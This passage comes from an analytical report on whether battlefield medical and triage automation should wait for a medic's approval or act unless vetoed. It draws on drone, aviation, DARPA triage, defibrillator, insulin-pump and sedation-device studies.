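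Dekker and Woods describe this as a double bind. Controllers who intervene early have little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft, since they don't yet know which ones the problem will affect. Waiting gives them better evidence but less time, and they take over in the middle of a worsening situation. Experience may not teach them the right moment, because after an early intervention they can't tell whether it was necessary. After several apparently needless interventions, they may start waiting longer, until a near miss makes them cautious again.

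Suppose the soldier's wound reopens while the pump is giving him norepinephrine. Ten minutes later his blood pressure is 64 and the dose has doubled. He may be bleeding under the dressing, or his vessels may need more of the drug. If the medic leaves her choking patient to check on the soldier, she may find nothing wrong. After another half hour, the dose is ten times its starting level. She now has a good reason to intervene, but the soldier has lost much more blood, and she can't safely stop the drug all at once.

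The exercise used still radar pictures, had only six participants and set no firm time limit, so it helps explain the dilemma but doesn't show how often people would get the timing wrong. Some of the pressure against early intervention was also specific to aviation, where pilots and airlines resist restrictions and spacing aircraft further apart slows all the traffic. A medic can lift a dressing without anyone's permission, but doing so takes time away from another patient.

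Dekker and Woods doubt that alarms can solve the problem, because designers must set the threshold in advance and the alarm then typically sounds too early or too late. They would rather the automation continuously showed how much effort it needs to stay on target. A pump could do this by displaying the blood pressure together with the change in dose. A pressure of 64 looks acceptable alone but worrying next to a dose that has doubled in ten minutes.

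The experiments by Porat and colleagues suggest that a better display can help operators notice problems much sooner. Five experienced drone operators monitored the technical health of five drones, at first by comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, which took five minutes per drone. When the researchers put all the drones on one screen and marked each reading as normal, warning or fault, the time fell to two minutes, and operators spotted most faults within about five seconds. An alert for drones that strayed from their routes cut the time operators took to notice from three minutes to five seconds.

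Finding the cause of a fault was harder and took 13 minutes on average. After the researchers added graphs of each reading over time, operators usually found the cause in under five minutes, but they could monitor only about 10 drones instead of 15 to 17 because they spent more time investigating. The same five people took part each time, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, a medic probably needs both an alarm for when the dose is climbing and a graph to help her work out why.

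Making decisions limited the operators more than monitoring did. When Porat and colleagues asked ten operators to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline with three drones, seven gave up before the end. Other operators later managed three drones with extra software, but with four they felt lost, and some ignored one of the drones. The tasks were too different to compare 15 drones directly with three, but the results suggest that one medic could watch many more pumps than she could make treatment decisions for, provided that most of the pumps rarely needed her to intervene.

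### Default orders in hospitals

Hospital ordering software can also work by veto, placing an order automatically and letting the doctor cancel it. *Default Palliative Care Consultation for Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients* (Courtright et al., 2024) tested this in 11 American hospitals and analysed about 24,000 older patients with advanced lung disease, kidney failure or dementia. When doctors had to request a palliative care consultation themselves, 17% of patients received one. When the software ordered it by default, 44% did, and they received it about a day sooner on average. Length of stay, the trial's main outcome, did not change.

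A default can therefore greatly affect how many people receive a treatment, even when doctors can refuse it. The trial doesn't show whether doctors cancelled the right orders. It also compared the default order with usual care rather than with a recommendation awaiting approval, so part of the increase may have come from reminding doctors that the service existed.

A consultation is an easy test of the veto default, because an unnecessary one takes some staff time but does the patient little harm. Doctors also had far longer than 30 seconds to object. An unnecessary vasopressor infusion is more dangerous, and the person who should cancel it may not be watching.

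### The Army's study of nine medics

A study by the US Army Institute of Surgical Research should give better evidence about medics themselves. USAISR (2026) planned a randomised crossover trial in which nine Army combat medics would each complete three 30-minute sessions in a simulated evacuation vehicle. The trial would compare unsupported care with closed-loop fluid control and with remote support by telemedicine. In its recruitment flyer, *Volunteers Wanted for Casualty Care Research* (2026), the institute invited medics of all experience levels and promised training on a platform with an infusion pump and a ventilator.

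The researchers planned to record how many medical tasks each medic completed and how long they took. They would also measure how quickly the simulated casualty reached a systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure during each heartbeat) of 100 mmHg and how far it strayed from that target. Questionnaires would cover the medics' workload and their trust in the technology. A practice run in February 2026 tested the procedures but produced no research data.

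USAISR scheduled the sessions for the summer of 2026 and expected to publish a full report by autumn, but no results had appeared by early December. The institute used earlier research with clinicians to predict faster care, lower workload and favourable opinions of both technologies.

Even good results wouldn't settle which default to use, because the study compares types of support and its planned measures don't include how often medics catch a faulty treatment. The study also has only nine medics. If the researchers simply counted how many did better with a given kind of support, at least eight would have to improve before chance became an unlikely explanation.

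A more direct experiment would have each medic use the same controller in two sessions, with the controller waiting for approval in one and treating until overridden in the other. The order would vary between medics. The researchers could insert one false pressure reading into each session and give the medic a second patient to treat. With only nine medics, the experiment could reveal only a very large difference in how many errors people catch. The researchers could also measure how long the simulated casualty spent in shock under each default, which is easier to compare in a small group because it varies continuously.

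### How far drone and cockpit findings apply to medics

The effects of workload and time pressure probably carry over to casualty care. Drone operators made more errors in the busy mission, and experienced airline pilots missed more conflicts when they were rushed. Medics with several casualties face both conditions, and they also have to use their hands. There is little reason to think medical training would protect them from mistakes that pilots make in aircraft they know well.

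The rankings of consent and exception are less likely to carry over to casualty care, because they depend on how closely people watch the screen. In the drone studies, the operators' job was to watch it. A medic who glances at the pump every few minutes will miss most 30-second veto windows, but a request for approval can stay open until she looks again. The drone results may therefore overstate how many errors a busy medic would catch by vetoing. They also understate the disadvantage of waiting for approval, since she would take longer to answer.

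Medics also get much of their information from the patient rather than a screen. A drone operator could learn from an on-screen message that a target was off limits, but a medic may have to look at the dressing, feel the soldier's skin or listen to his breathing. In the drone experiment, some users of the timeline stopped checking the map. They tried to fire when the timeline showed that a strike was due, then found that the drone was circling the wrong target. A medic who approves a dose because the screen shows that it is due, without checking the patient, would make the same mistake.

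The person at the pump may also have much less training than the people in these studies. Paramedics and less-trained caregivers could eventually use closed-loop blood pressure devices in transport and military settings, according to *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*. Liu and colleagues found that flying experience made no significant difference in their simulator, but recognising an unsafe dose takes some medical knowledge.

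Approval looks better in the operating theatre. The anaesthetists in the abdominal surgery study refused about a fifth of proposed boluses, mostly because of bad signals, but each had only one patient to watch. A medic with one casualty and time to examine him could probably be just as selective, but with ten casualties she would be more like the pilots who consented under time pressure.

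## Defaults in triage recommendations

When a medic has ten casualties, a triage recommender proposes the order in which to treat them. The software gives no drugs or fluid, but it can act while she is busy. The table places four possible actions on the ten-level scale. The last three could instead wait for her approval, which would put them at level 5.

| Action | Level of automation | How easily someone can undo it |
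|---|---|---|
| Showing a category, such as "urgent", beside a casualty's name | 4, because the medic decides what to do about it | At once, unless she has already walked past him |
| Reordering the medic's list | 7, because the order changes and she then sees it | With one tap, but she can't recover time spent on the wrong patient |
| Reserving a unit of blood | 6 with a veto window, 7 without | Easily until the unit leaves cold storage, though another casualty may go without it in the meantime |
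| Sending a robot or vehicle | 6 with a veto window, 7 without | Only by bringing it back, and not at all if the enemy destroys it |

Recalling an evacuation vehicle to collect someone else can be dangerous. The drone that Newdick describes was leaving what Ukraine calls a drone-saturated kill zone, and recalling it would have meant crossing that zone again.

Even the first two actions, which look harmless by comparison, can determine who gets treated, because a busy medic may treat casualties in the order their names appear on the screen.

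### Why triage differs from adjusting a drug

When a pump gives the wrong dose, it harms the patient wearing the sensor, and the next reading may reveal the harm, but a wrong triage decision can harm patients other than the one it concerns. Suppose a medic spends six minutes on each of five casualties, and the software moves the fifth to the top of her list. She reaches him 24 minutes sooner, and the other four each wait six minutes longer. The total waiting time is the same, so the new order helps only if he needs those minutes more than they do.

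The DARPA Triage Challenge was a three-year contest in which robots and drones assessed simulated casualties. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) define urgent bleeding as needing treatment within five minutes and an urgent airway injury as needing it within ten.

Evacuation places are even scarcer than the medic's time. The DARPA Triage Challenge final simulated a tornado hitting an outdoor market, with 54 casualties (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*). The rules allowed between four and 12 seats on the first vehicles, so even with 12, more than three quarters of the casualties would have had to wait.

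A veto is harder to use well when sending one casualty means leaving another. If the screen shows "Sending A", the medic will probably check whether A is badly hurt. She also needs to know who loses the place, so the screen should show "Sending A, leaving B".

### Five casualties and one place

Suppose five soldiers are wounded and an evacuation robot has room for one.

- A has blood-soaked trousers, but a comrade has already stopped the bleeding with a tourniquet.
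- B has a small fragment wound in the belly and is bleeding slowly inside, which only a surgeon can stop.
- C is bleeding from the arm, and the medic has both hands on the wound until minute eight.
- D has a broken ankle.
- E has burned hands and can walk.

The software overestimates casualty A's injury because of the blood on his clothes, and it ranks him first and casualty B second. Their comrades will load whichever man it ranks first.

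| Minute | Event | Recommend-and-wait | Act-unless-vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The software ranks A first | Asks to send A | Announces that A will leave in two minutes |
| 2 | The medic hasn't answered | The robot stays | The robot leaves with A |
| 5 | B's condition worsens and the software moves him to the top | The request changes from A to B | B is first in line for a robot that has gone |
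| 8 | The medic looks at the screen | She approves B, who leaves | She recalls the robot |
| 14 | | B has been travelling for six minutes | The robot returns and B leaves |

Waiting works better here because B gets worse before anyone commits the only place, but only if the software updates its request. If the list stayed as it was at minute zero, the medic might approve A at minute eight, and the wrong man would leave six minutes later than under the act-unless-vetoed default. If the list does update, the name could change just as she reaches for the button, so the screen should show that B has replaced A, and why.

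If A really had been the worst injured, acting would have got him away six minutes sooner. In the table, the mistake costs B six minutes, so if every minute matters equally, the software needs to be right more than half the time. But suppose the medic can't recall the robot and the next one comes three hours after the first request. The mistake then costs B 172 minutes, and the break-even accuracy rises to 97%. (Both figures assume that the medic never vetoes in time but catches the mistake whenever the software asks her.)

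If the robot has to wait for her answer and she never gives one, it never leaves. Sending A would then be better than sending nobody, though sending B would be better still. Software that has to choose without her should therefore choose as late as it safely can. For example, if the robot can't move until dark, the software gains nothing by selecting a passenger at noon.

### ATRACT

ATRACT is a British university project to build a drone that helps medics with triage. Lee, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* that qualified staff keep authority over each casualty's category, treatment and evacuation priority. The researchers don't intend the system to operate above "Autonomy Level 3". Software that proposes a single category is at level 4 on the ten-level scale, so they may be using a different scale. The drone had not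 reached the testing phase, and the team doesn't plan to deploy this version.

The inputs are drone video and chest-strap readings of heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. The intended output is a rating of low, mild or severe injury. However, the accuracy figures in *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026) come from an easier task, in which the software had to recognise which of six actions a healthy cadet was performing. The cadets acted out an arm injury, a head injury, limping and collapsing, and also crawled and ran uninjured.

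The system was right 85.7% of the time with video and sensors together, 71.4% with video alone and 57.1% with all four sensor readings alone. Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of one-seventh, so the test set may have had as few as seven clips. If so, adding the sensors to the video gave one more correct answer.

The cadets' vital signs were also normal, so the team altered some of them using a model trained on intensive-care records. For example, this model made the readings for an acted arm injury resemble those of a bleeding patient. Without this step, the team's own model scored 71.4%, no better than video alone. The tests also count crawling as uninjured, but a soldier with a shattered leg may crawl because he can't walk.

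The separate scores for video and sensors give a rough idea of how ATRACT might perform if one of them failed. Mixed-up data could be worse than missing data. The tracking software can confuse soldiers when they overlap or leave the picture, so the team wrote a step that matches them again by position and path. If that step failed, one soldier's pulse would appear under another's name, and that single error could raise a healthy soldier's priority and lower a dying soldier's.

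Lee and colleagues also worry about forged orders, such as a cloned voice telling the drone to ignore a casualty. They propose checking every sender's identity and adding casualty-priority rules that no command can override. The identity check is a good idea, but a rule that blocks a forged order would also block the same order from the medic, which is hard to reconcile with giving her the final say.

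### A network that fills in missing findings

Team Chiron, which included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, entered the DARPA challenge with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities in which observing one sign changes the estimated chance of others. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) report in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* that three emergency-medicine experts supplied the rules because no suitable training data existed. One rule was that losing part of a leg almost always causes severe bleeding. The team gave strong links like this a probability of 80% to 95%.

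*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two drones searched for casualties and signs of bleeding, while three four-legged robots examined people more closely with cameras, radar and a microphone. Separate programs turned these signals into findings, and the network estimated any that were missing. For each casualty, it produced nine findings: severe bleeding, breathing distress, wounds in four regions of the body, and the responses of the eyes, voice and limbs.

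The team tested the system on 20 simulated casualties in the challenge's 2024 round, which makes 180 possible findings.

| | Robots alone | Robots with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |
| Left blank | 125 | 9 |

The team describes this as a rise in accuracy from 14% to 53%, but wrong findings also rose, from 30 to 75. The network answered many more questions, and its answers were only somewhat more reliable, with 56% correct compared with 46%. The nine remaining blanks were all for one casualty whom the robots never found.

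Filling a blank is itself a default, and whether it helps depends on what the medic does with the answer. A blank next to "severe bleeding" may prompt her to check, whereas a wrong "absent" may lead her to skip the check. Filling the blanks seems worthwhile for severe bleeding, since correct findings doubled from six to 12 and wrong ones rose only from six to seven. Still, tossing a coin for each of the 19 casualties would get at least 12 right 18% of the time. For head wounds, the robots on their own reported nothing, so every answer was an inference. Fifteen of the 19 were right, but a medic should be able to see that no camera had detected a wound.

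One wrong label can also cause further errors. The 2025 paper explains that the network treats a label from a camera program as certain. If the program mistook a folded leg for an amputation, the network would probably infer severe bleeding too, and an automatic list would move that casualty up. The 2026 paper calls the labels "uncertain evidence" in one passage and direct evidence in another. It warns that small errors could cascade in this way, though the team had not seen it happen.

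The 2024 scoring encouraged guessing, because a wrong finding and a blank both earned nothing. In 2025 the organisers deducted points for wrong submissions. Chiron finished sixth in DARPA's results with 357 points, while the winner, DART, scored 728. The penalties may have contributed to this result, but the test had also changed. DARPA (2025) describes a simulated plane crash and a night ambush, with smoke and darkness obscuring the casualties.

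### What the DARPA final rewarded

In the 2026 final, team members could not confirm or reject the software's triage categories, so the categories reached the medics without anyone's approval. The medics still chose whom to treat.

In the rapid-triage test, a wrong category lost half as many points as a correct one gained. Setting speed aside, reporting any category that was more than one-third likely to be right raised the expected score. Calling a bleeding casualty "non-urgent" lost the same number of points as calling a sprained ankle "urgent". This scoring is a reasonable way to measure accuracy but a poor guide to when software should act by itself.

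When medics joined the robots, teams could revise a casualty's evacuation priority as often as they liked. The judges counted only the last version, which they compared with the casualty's condition in the final five minutes. A real robot evacuates whoever is ranked first when it leaves, and a later correction can't give that place to someone else.

Violante reports that RoboScout, a University of Maryland team, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom drones and three Spot robots. The prize is weak evidence that the team's recommendations saved more simulated lives. According to DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, only 20% of the combined medic-and-machine score depended on how many severely injured casualties the medics treated in time. Half of the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines found and categorised people. Teams could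 earn 15 bonus points for running their machines autonomously at least 60% of the time.

### Delegating decisions with no correct answer

The contest scored every category against a known answer, but DARPA's In the Moment programme studies triage decisions that have none. The programme aims to build algorithms for battlefield triage that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*). DARPA (2023) reports that Turek, who managed the programme, defined difficult decisions as ones where trusted decision-makers disagree and no correct answer exists.

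In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with DARPA at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists four attributes that the trials examined:

- merit, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first
- the quality of life a patient might have afterwards
- the length of life a patient might have
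- affiliation, such as whether to favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable

The researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities matched or differed from the participant's. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and chose whether they would delegate to the medic. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

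Delegation differs from both defaults because the medic approves once, in advance, and the software then acts at level 7 or above. Dstl suggests that greater confidence in delegating could allow larger groups to be treated sooner. Its March 2026 account doesn't include results, and the trial measured willingness to delegate rather than patient outcomes.

Hiding the AI made it easier to isolate the effect of shared priorities. But people may be less willing to delegate to a medic they know is a machine. Matching priorities could also make mistakes harder to catch, because a medic is least likely to question a choice she would have made herself. If she favours soldiers from her own unit, a matched AI would repeat the bias, and she might trust it more for doing so. Lee and colleagues point out that the Geneva Conventions require impartiality, so some human preferences shouldn't be copied.

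### Automatic upgrades and approved downgrades

Triage software can use different defaults for different changes. It could raise a casualty's priority automatically but wait for a person's approval before lowering it or recommending that nobody treat him. The main argument for this is that medics tend to catch wrong upgrades quickly. A medic who goes to a wrongly upgraded casualty sees within seconds that he is fine, but she may not visit a wrongly downgraded one until it is too late.

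The argument is strongest for the category "deceased", which DARPA's rules define as having no signs of life. Rusiecki and colleagues (2026) note that camera or body movement can hide the motion of a breathing chest. If software labels an unconscious soldier dead and removes him from the list, nobody may ever discover the mistake. When no medic is available to confirm a death, the software should leave him on the list and keep checking for signs of life.

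The objection is that every upgrade takes resources from another casualty. Suppose four of 20 casualties urgently need surgery, and there are four evacuation places. Software with a low threshold labels 90% of the urgent casualties as urgent, along with 25% of the other 16. On average, 7.6 people then compete for four places, and if the software doesn't rank them, only about 1.9 of the four urgent casualties get one. Software with a higher threshold labels 75% of the urgent casualties and 5% of the others, or 3.8 people on average. All of them get a place, including three of the four who need surgery, so this version evacuates more urgent casualties even though it fails to label more of them.

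Repeated scans make the problem worse. If each scan has an independent 5% chance of wrongly upgrading a non-urgent casualty, about 40% of non-urgent casualties will have moved up after ten scans. They stay there until a medic approves the downgrades, which she is probably too busy to do. Eventually the list contains so many urgent names that it no longer helps her choose whom to treat first.

A better version would use the rule only to direct the medic's attention. The software could automatically suggest that she look at someone next, since a false alarm might take 30 seconds of her time. If an upgrade would take a seat or a unit of blood from another casualty, it should count as a downgrade for that other casualty and wait for approval. If a vehicle has to leave before anyone answers, the software should fill the seats using its latest estimate of each casualty's condition, rather than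 the highest category each has received.

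## What existing medical devices do when nobody responds

Studies of resuscitation controllers have rarely tested what happens when nobody responds, but four civilian devices provide evidence: a wearable defibrillator, the defibrillators in public places, insulin pumps that can stop by themselves, and a machine that sedated patients outside the operating theatre. Each follows a fixed rule when nobody responds.

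### A vest that shocks unless the patient stops it

A wearable defibrillator is a vest for people at temporary risk of sudden cardiac arrest, often in the first weeks after a heart attack. Its electrodes monitor the heart for two dangerous rhythms. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers and pumps almost no blood, so the patient passes out within seconds and soon dies without a shock. In ventricular tachycardia, the heart beats very fast, and the patient may collapse or may stay awake. If the vest detects either rhythm, it delivers a shock unless the patient vetoes it.

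*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps leading to a shock in the LifeVest, a widely used wearable defibrillator. The device takes five or six seconds to detect a rhythm and another ten to confirm it. Then it vibrates, sounds a siren and plays a spoken warning to bystanders. The earliest shock comes 30 seconds after detection. Doctors can allow more time for tachycardia, the less urgent rhythm. *False Alarms in Wearable Cardioverter Defibrillators* (Dang, Lacour and colleagues, 2024) reports that at one Berlin hospital, most patients had 60 seconds to respond to a tachycardia alarm, and all had 25 seconds to respond to a fibrillation alarm.

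The patient vetoes the vest's shock by holding down two buttons. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2015) explains that if he lets go, the alarms resume and the vest prepares to shock again. It can give up to five shocks if the rhythm continues. The veto therefore lasts only as long as he can hold the buttons, and if he faints and lets go, the treatment goes ahead.

Four studies counted how many patients received shocks. *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator after Myocardial Infarction* (Olgin, Pletcher and colleagues, 2018) reports VEST, the only randomised trial. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* (Wäßnig, Günther and colleagues, 2016) and *Sudden cardiac death in newly diagnosed non-ischaemic or ischaemic cardiomyopathy* (Duncker, Marijon and colleagues, 2025) analyse German records from different periods. *Protected risk stratification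 with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports the European registry figures. ZOLL, which makes the LifeVest, helped pay for the randomised trial and funded the 2025 German study.

| Patients given the vest | Received a correct shock | Received a mistaken shock | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,524 in the randomised trial | 20 | 9 | 69% |
| 6,043 in Germany, 2010–2013 | 94 | 26 | 78% |
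| 19,598 in Germany, 2021–2023 | 252 | 105 | 71% |
| 781 in the European registry | 10 | 2 | 83% |

An accuracy of 70% is ample here, though it would be poor for many treatments. If every correct shock saved a life and one mistaken shock in ten killed the patient, which is surely an overestimate of the deaths, the break-even accuracy would be 9%. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, object that a correct shock doesn't prove that the patient would otherwise have died, because some fast rhythms stop by themselves. Even if only half of the correct shocks saved a life, the break-even accuracy would be 17%.

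### How the vest avoids mistaken shocks

The vest's alarms are much less accurate than its shocks. In the Swiss registry studied by Kovacs and colleagues, 456 patients had 10,653 alarms. In 2,996 of these, the vest detected an abnormal rhythm for at least 30 seconds, but only 111 (3.7%) were real tachycardia or fibrillation. Electrical noise, for example from a loose electrode, caused most of the others. If the vest had delivered a shock every time it detected an abnormal rhythm for 30 seconds, about 26 of every 27 shocks would have been mistakes. It actually shocked patients in 17 episodes, and all 17 were correct.

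Dang and colleagues counted 3,019 false alarms in 78 patients, and none of the alarms led to a shock. Patients ended 61% of them by pressing the button. The other 39% stopped without anyone doing anything, because the vest kept measuring and the false signal disappeared.

Implanted defibrillators, which have no button, give further evidence that waiting can help even when nobody responds. De Sensi and colleagues describe the PREPARE study, in which doctors set the implants to wait longer and treat less aggressively. In the first year, 9% of these patients received a shock, compared with 17% of patients under the usual settings, and they didn't faint more often. A 30-second countdown on a casualty's pump could therefore be useful even if the medic is absent, provided the pump uses the time to recheck its reading.

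The button also prevents shocks that the patient doesn't need yet. In 89 of the 111 real episodes in Switzerland, the patient was awake and held off the shock. Wäßnig and colleagues found 242 such episodes in 70 patients. Some lasted more than eight minutes, and all ended without treatment. The vest had identified the rhythm correctly each time, but only the button could indicate whether the patient could tolerate it.

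Patients sometimes fail to cancel a mistaken shock and sometimes cancel a shock they need. In the earlier German study, patients received 13 mistaken shocks after false detections that they didn't cancel. In VEST, 69 patients cancelled a shock at least once. Three of them received a correct shock within a few minutes but died. They may have been awake when they pressed the button and then deteriorated, and it is impossible to know whether an earlier shock would have saved them.

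Overall, the VEST trial didn't show that the vest prevents sudden death. Over 90 days, 1.6% of patients with a vest died suddenly or from a dangerous heart rhythm, compared with 2.4% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that many patients took the vest off. Of the 48 who died in the vest group, 36 weren't wearing it at the time.

False alarms may be part of the problem. One patient in Berlin stopped wearing the vest because of them and then died of sudden cardiac arrest. However, neither the Swiss nor the Berlin study found that patients with more alarms wore the vest for fewer hours a day. It is worth checking whether medics would tolerate false alarms from a pump as well, since they can switch it off and go back to treating by hand.

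### Public defibrillators with and without a button

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is the type of defibrillator found in stations and offices. A rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the device checks whether a shock would help. If it would, a *semi-automatic* AED charges and waits for the rescuer to press a button, which makes it a recommend-and-wait device. A *fully automatic* AED warns everyone to stand clear and gives the shock itself. Of the four devices, AEDs are the closest to a casualty's pump because the person who has to respond is not the patient.

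Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, randomised 236 new medical students to treat a manikin with either a semi-automatic or an automatic training defibrillator. The semi-automatic device was ready to give a simulated shock 18 seconds after it began analysing the heart rhythm, and it sounded a tone until the student pressed the button. The automatic device gave its simulated shock after 21 seconds.

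The students were faster with the button. Without any instruction, they took an average of 77.5 seconds from the start of the test to the shock with the button, and 85.2 seconds with the automatic version. A week later, after a 15-minute lecture, they took 55.0 seconds with the button and 59.6 seconds with the automatic version. The automatic version's built-in three-second delay explains only part of the gap, and Beckers and colleagues suspect that the timing of the voice prompts explains some of the rest.

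In the second test, three students with the automatic version never gave a shock. The voice prompts confused them, and they switched the device off while trying to press a shock button. A medic used to approving doses could make a similar mistake with a pump that doesn't need approval, especially if it looks like one that does.

These students had one patient and nothing else to do, which is the best case for a device that waits. Even then, averages can hide long delays. Avive's *Semi-Automatic vs. Fully Automatic AEDs*, a manufacturer's summary of other people's research, reports times from attaching the pads to the first shock in another experiment. The average was 22 seconds for 68 people using the automatic version and 24 seconds for 82 people using the semi-automatic one, but the automatic times ranged from 18 to 29 seconds and the semi-automatic times from 11 to 99.

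Beckers and colleagues cite an estimate that survival falls by 10% for each minute without a shock. At that rate, the slowest person's extra 75 seconds would reduce the patient's chance of survival by about 12%, an effect that comparing averages would almost completely hide.

Some rescuers never press the shock button. Avive reports that in 1,091 cases where the device advised a shock, operator error prevented 33 shocks (3%). Some operators removed the device or switched it off instead of pressing the button. In another study that Avive cites, untrained nurses made errors 7% of the time with semi-automatic devices and never with automatic ones. Avive sells defibrillators and gives few details of either study, so these figures are only a rough guide.

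### Does the button protect bystanders?

The usual argument for the button is that it makes the rescuer check that nobody is touching the patient. Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, tested this with untrained members of the public. A bystander kept a hand on a manikin's upper arm while each rescuer treated it. The researchers could analyse 150 of the 176 attempts.

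| | Fully automatic | Semi-automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander clear of the patient at the shock | 37% | 23% |
| Both rescuer and bystander clear | 34% | 18% |

The button didn't make anyone safer. Rescuers kept themselves clear about equally often with both versions, and the bystander was clear more often with the automatic one. The difference for the bystander alone could be due to chance, but the combined difference probably isn't. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic version's extra spoken instructions helped, and that rescuers with a button to press paid less attention to the bystander.

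This is rare evidence on the last bracket in the decision model, 1 − v − a, which is the extra share of errors caught by requiring approval instead of allowing a veto. Suppose the error is giving a shock while the bystander is touching the patient. People with the button gave the shock anyway in 77% of cases (a = 0.77), while those without it got the bystander clear in 37% (v = 0.37). The bracket is therefore −0.14, meaning people caught fewer errors with the approval step than with the automatic version. If that were true of a casualty's pump, acting unless vetoed would be better however often the pump was wrong.

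The safest conclusion is only that a button doesn't guarantee a check. The rescuers had to notice a hand on an arm, not judge whether the shock itself was correct. The students Beckers and colleagues tested did much better at staying clear, but they had no bystander to watch. Without instruction, 96% gave the shock safely with the automatic version and 92% with the semi-automatic one. Clear instructions just before the treatment may matter more than a button.

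### Insulin pumps that stop themselves

People with type 1 diabetes can't make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so many wear a pump that supplies it steadily. If the pump gives too much, their glucose can fall far enough to cause seizures or unconsciousness, often during sleep. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes the Paradigm Veo, the first commercial pump with a rule for handling low glucose. When a sensor under the skin detects low glucose, the pump sounds an alarm. If the patient doesn't acknowledge it, the pump stops the insulin for up to two hours. Delivery then resumes at the rate already programmed, as *Severe Hypoglycemia* explains, even if the patient still hasn't responded.

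A patient who doesn't respond to an insulin pump's low-glucose alarm may be asleep, unconscious or out of earshot. The pump can't distinguish these cases, but it should stop delivering insulin in all three. This makes its rule much easier to design than one for a pump that gives drugs to raise blood pressure, where the right action may depend on why the pressure fell.

The two-hour limit balances two dangers. *Closed-loop insulin delivery* reports that low glucose lasting two to four hours may lead to seizures. But a patient who goes too long without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. If the sensor is wrong and the patient's glucose was never low, every extra hour without insulin makes ketoacidosis more likely. The limit therefore caps the harm that one false reading can do while the patient sleeps, but it also means that a patient whose glucose is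 still low after two hours starts to receive insulin again.

The ASPIRE In-Home trial tested the rule by randomising people living at home to a pump that could stop insulin automatically or to one with the same kind of sensor and alarms but no automatic stop. Patients with the automatic stop had fewer and milder episodes of low glucose at night, and their long-term average glucose did not get measurably worse.

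This trial comes close to directly testing the two defaults. Both groups could hear an alarm, but one group had to wake up and act on it. The result supports acting by default when the person responsible is asleep, but the action was gentle and the patients' lives rarely depended on a single alarm.

Other trials had similar results. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review, concludes that the rule reduces low glucose but slightly increases high glucose. False alarms also seem to do little harm, since *Closed-loop insulin delivery* reports only mild rises in glucose and minimal signs of acid build-up after insulin is temporarily stopped.

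Newer pumps act before the glucose is low. The MiniMed 640G stops the insulin when glucose is less than 70 mg/dl above the patient's chosen limit and the pump predicts it will be within about 20 mg/dl of that limit in 30 minutes. With a limit of 70, for example, the pump stops if the reading is 130 and the forecast is 85. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* reports that predictive stops reduce low glucose more effectively. Forecasts are less certain than readings, but the pump can act on them because a short pause in insulin does little harm.

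### Silence as a sign of too much sedation

Sedasys was a machine that delivered propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during procedures outside the operating theatre. Too much propofol can stop a patient breathing. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* describes how the machine monitored blood pressure, oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and heart rhythm, and also played sounds to the patient to check whether they responded. If they didn't, the machine treated this as a sign of oversedation and reduced the dose.

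The patient's response was therefore a measurement, like blood pressure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of prompts reach an oversedated patient, and that oversedated patients miss 90% of prompts while properly sedated ones miss 10%. Out of 100 prompts, 4.5 go unanswered because of oversedation and 9.5 for other reasons, such as the patient not hearing. One missed prompt raises the estimated chance of oversedation from 5% to 32%. Two in a row raise it to 81%, if the misses are independent.

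Even 32% accuracy may be enough to justify reducing the propofol. A patient who receives slightly too little may be uncomfortable for a minute, while one who receives too much may stop breathing. If oversedation does four times as much harm as an unnecessary reduction, the break-even accuracy is 20%.

The FDA approved Sedasys in 2013, but it failed in the market. The review discusses it alongside another failed product and suggests that such products may fail because of safety, quality or money. The market failure is weak evidence about Sedasys's rule for what to do when nobody responds.

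### What silence means for each device

| Device | Who has to respond | What silence probably means | What the device then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable defibrillator | The patient | The patient is unconscious | Gives a shock |
| Semi-automatic AED | A rescuer beside the patient | The rescuer is hesitating or confused | Keeps waiting |
| Fully automatic AED | Nobody | Nothing, since no response is needed | Gives a shock |
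| Insulin pump | The patient | The patient is asleep, unconscious or out of earshot | Stops insulin for up to two hours |
| Sedasys | The patient | The patient is too deeply sedated | Reduces the drug |
| Casualty's pump | The medic | The medic is busy, hasn't noticed or is absent | Acts or waits, depending on its default |

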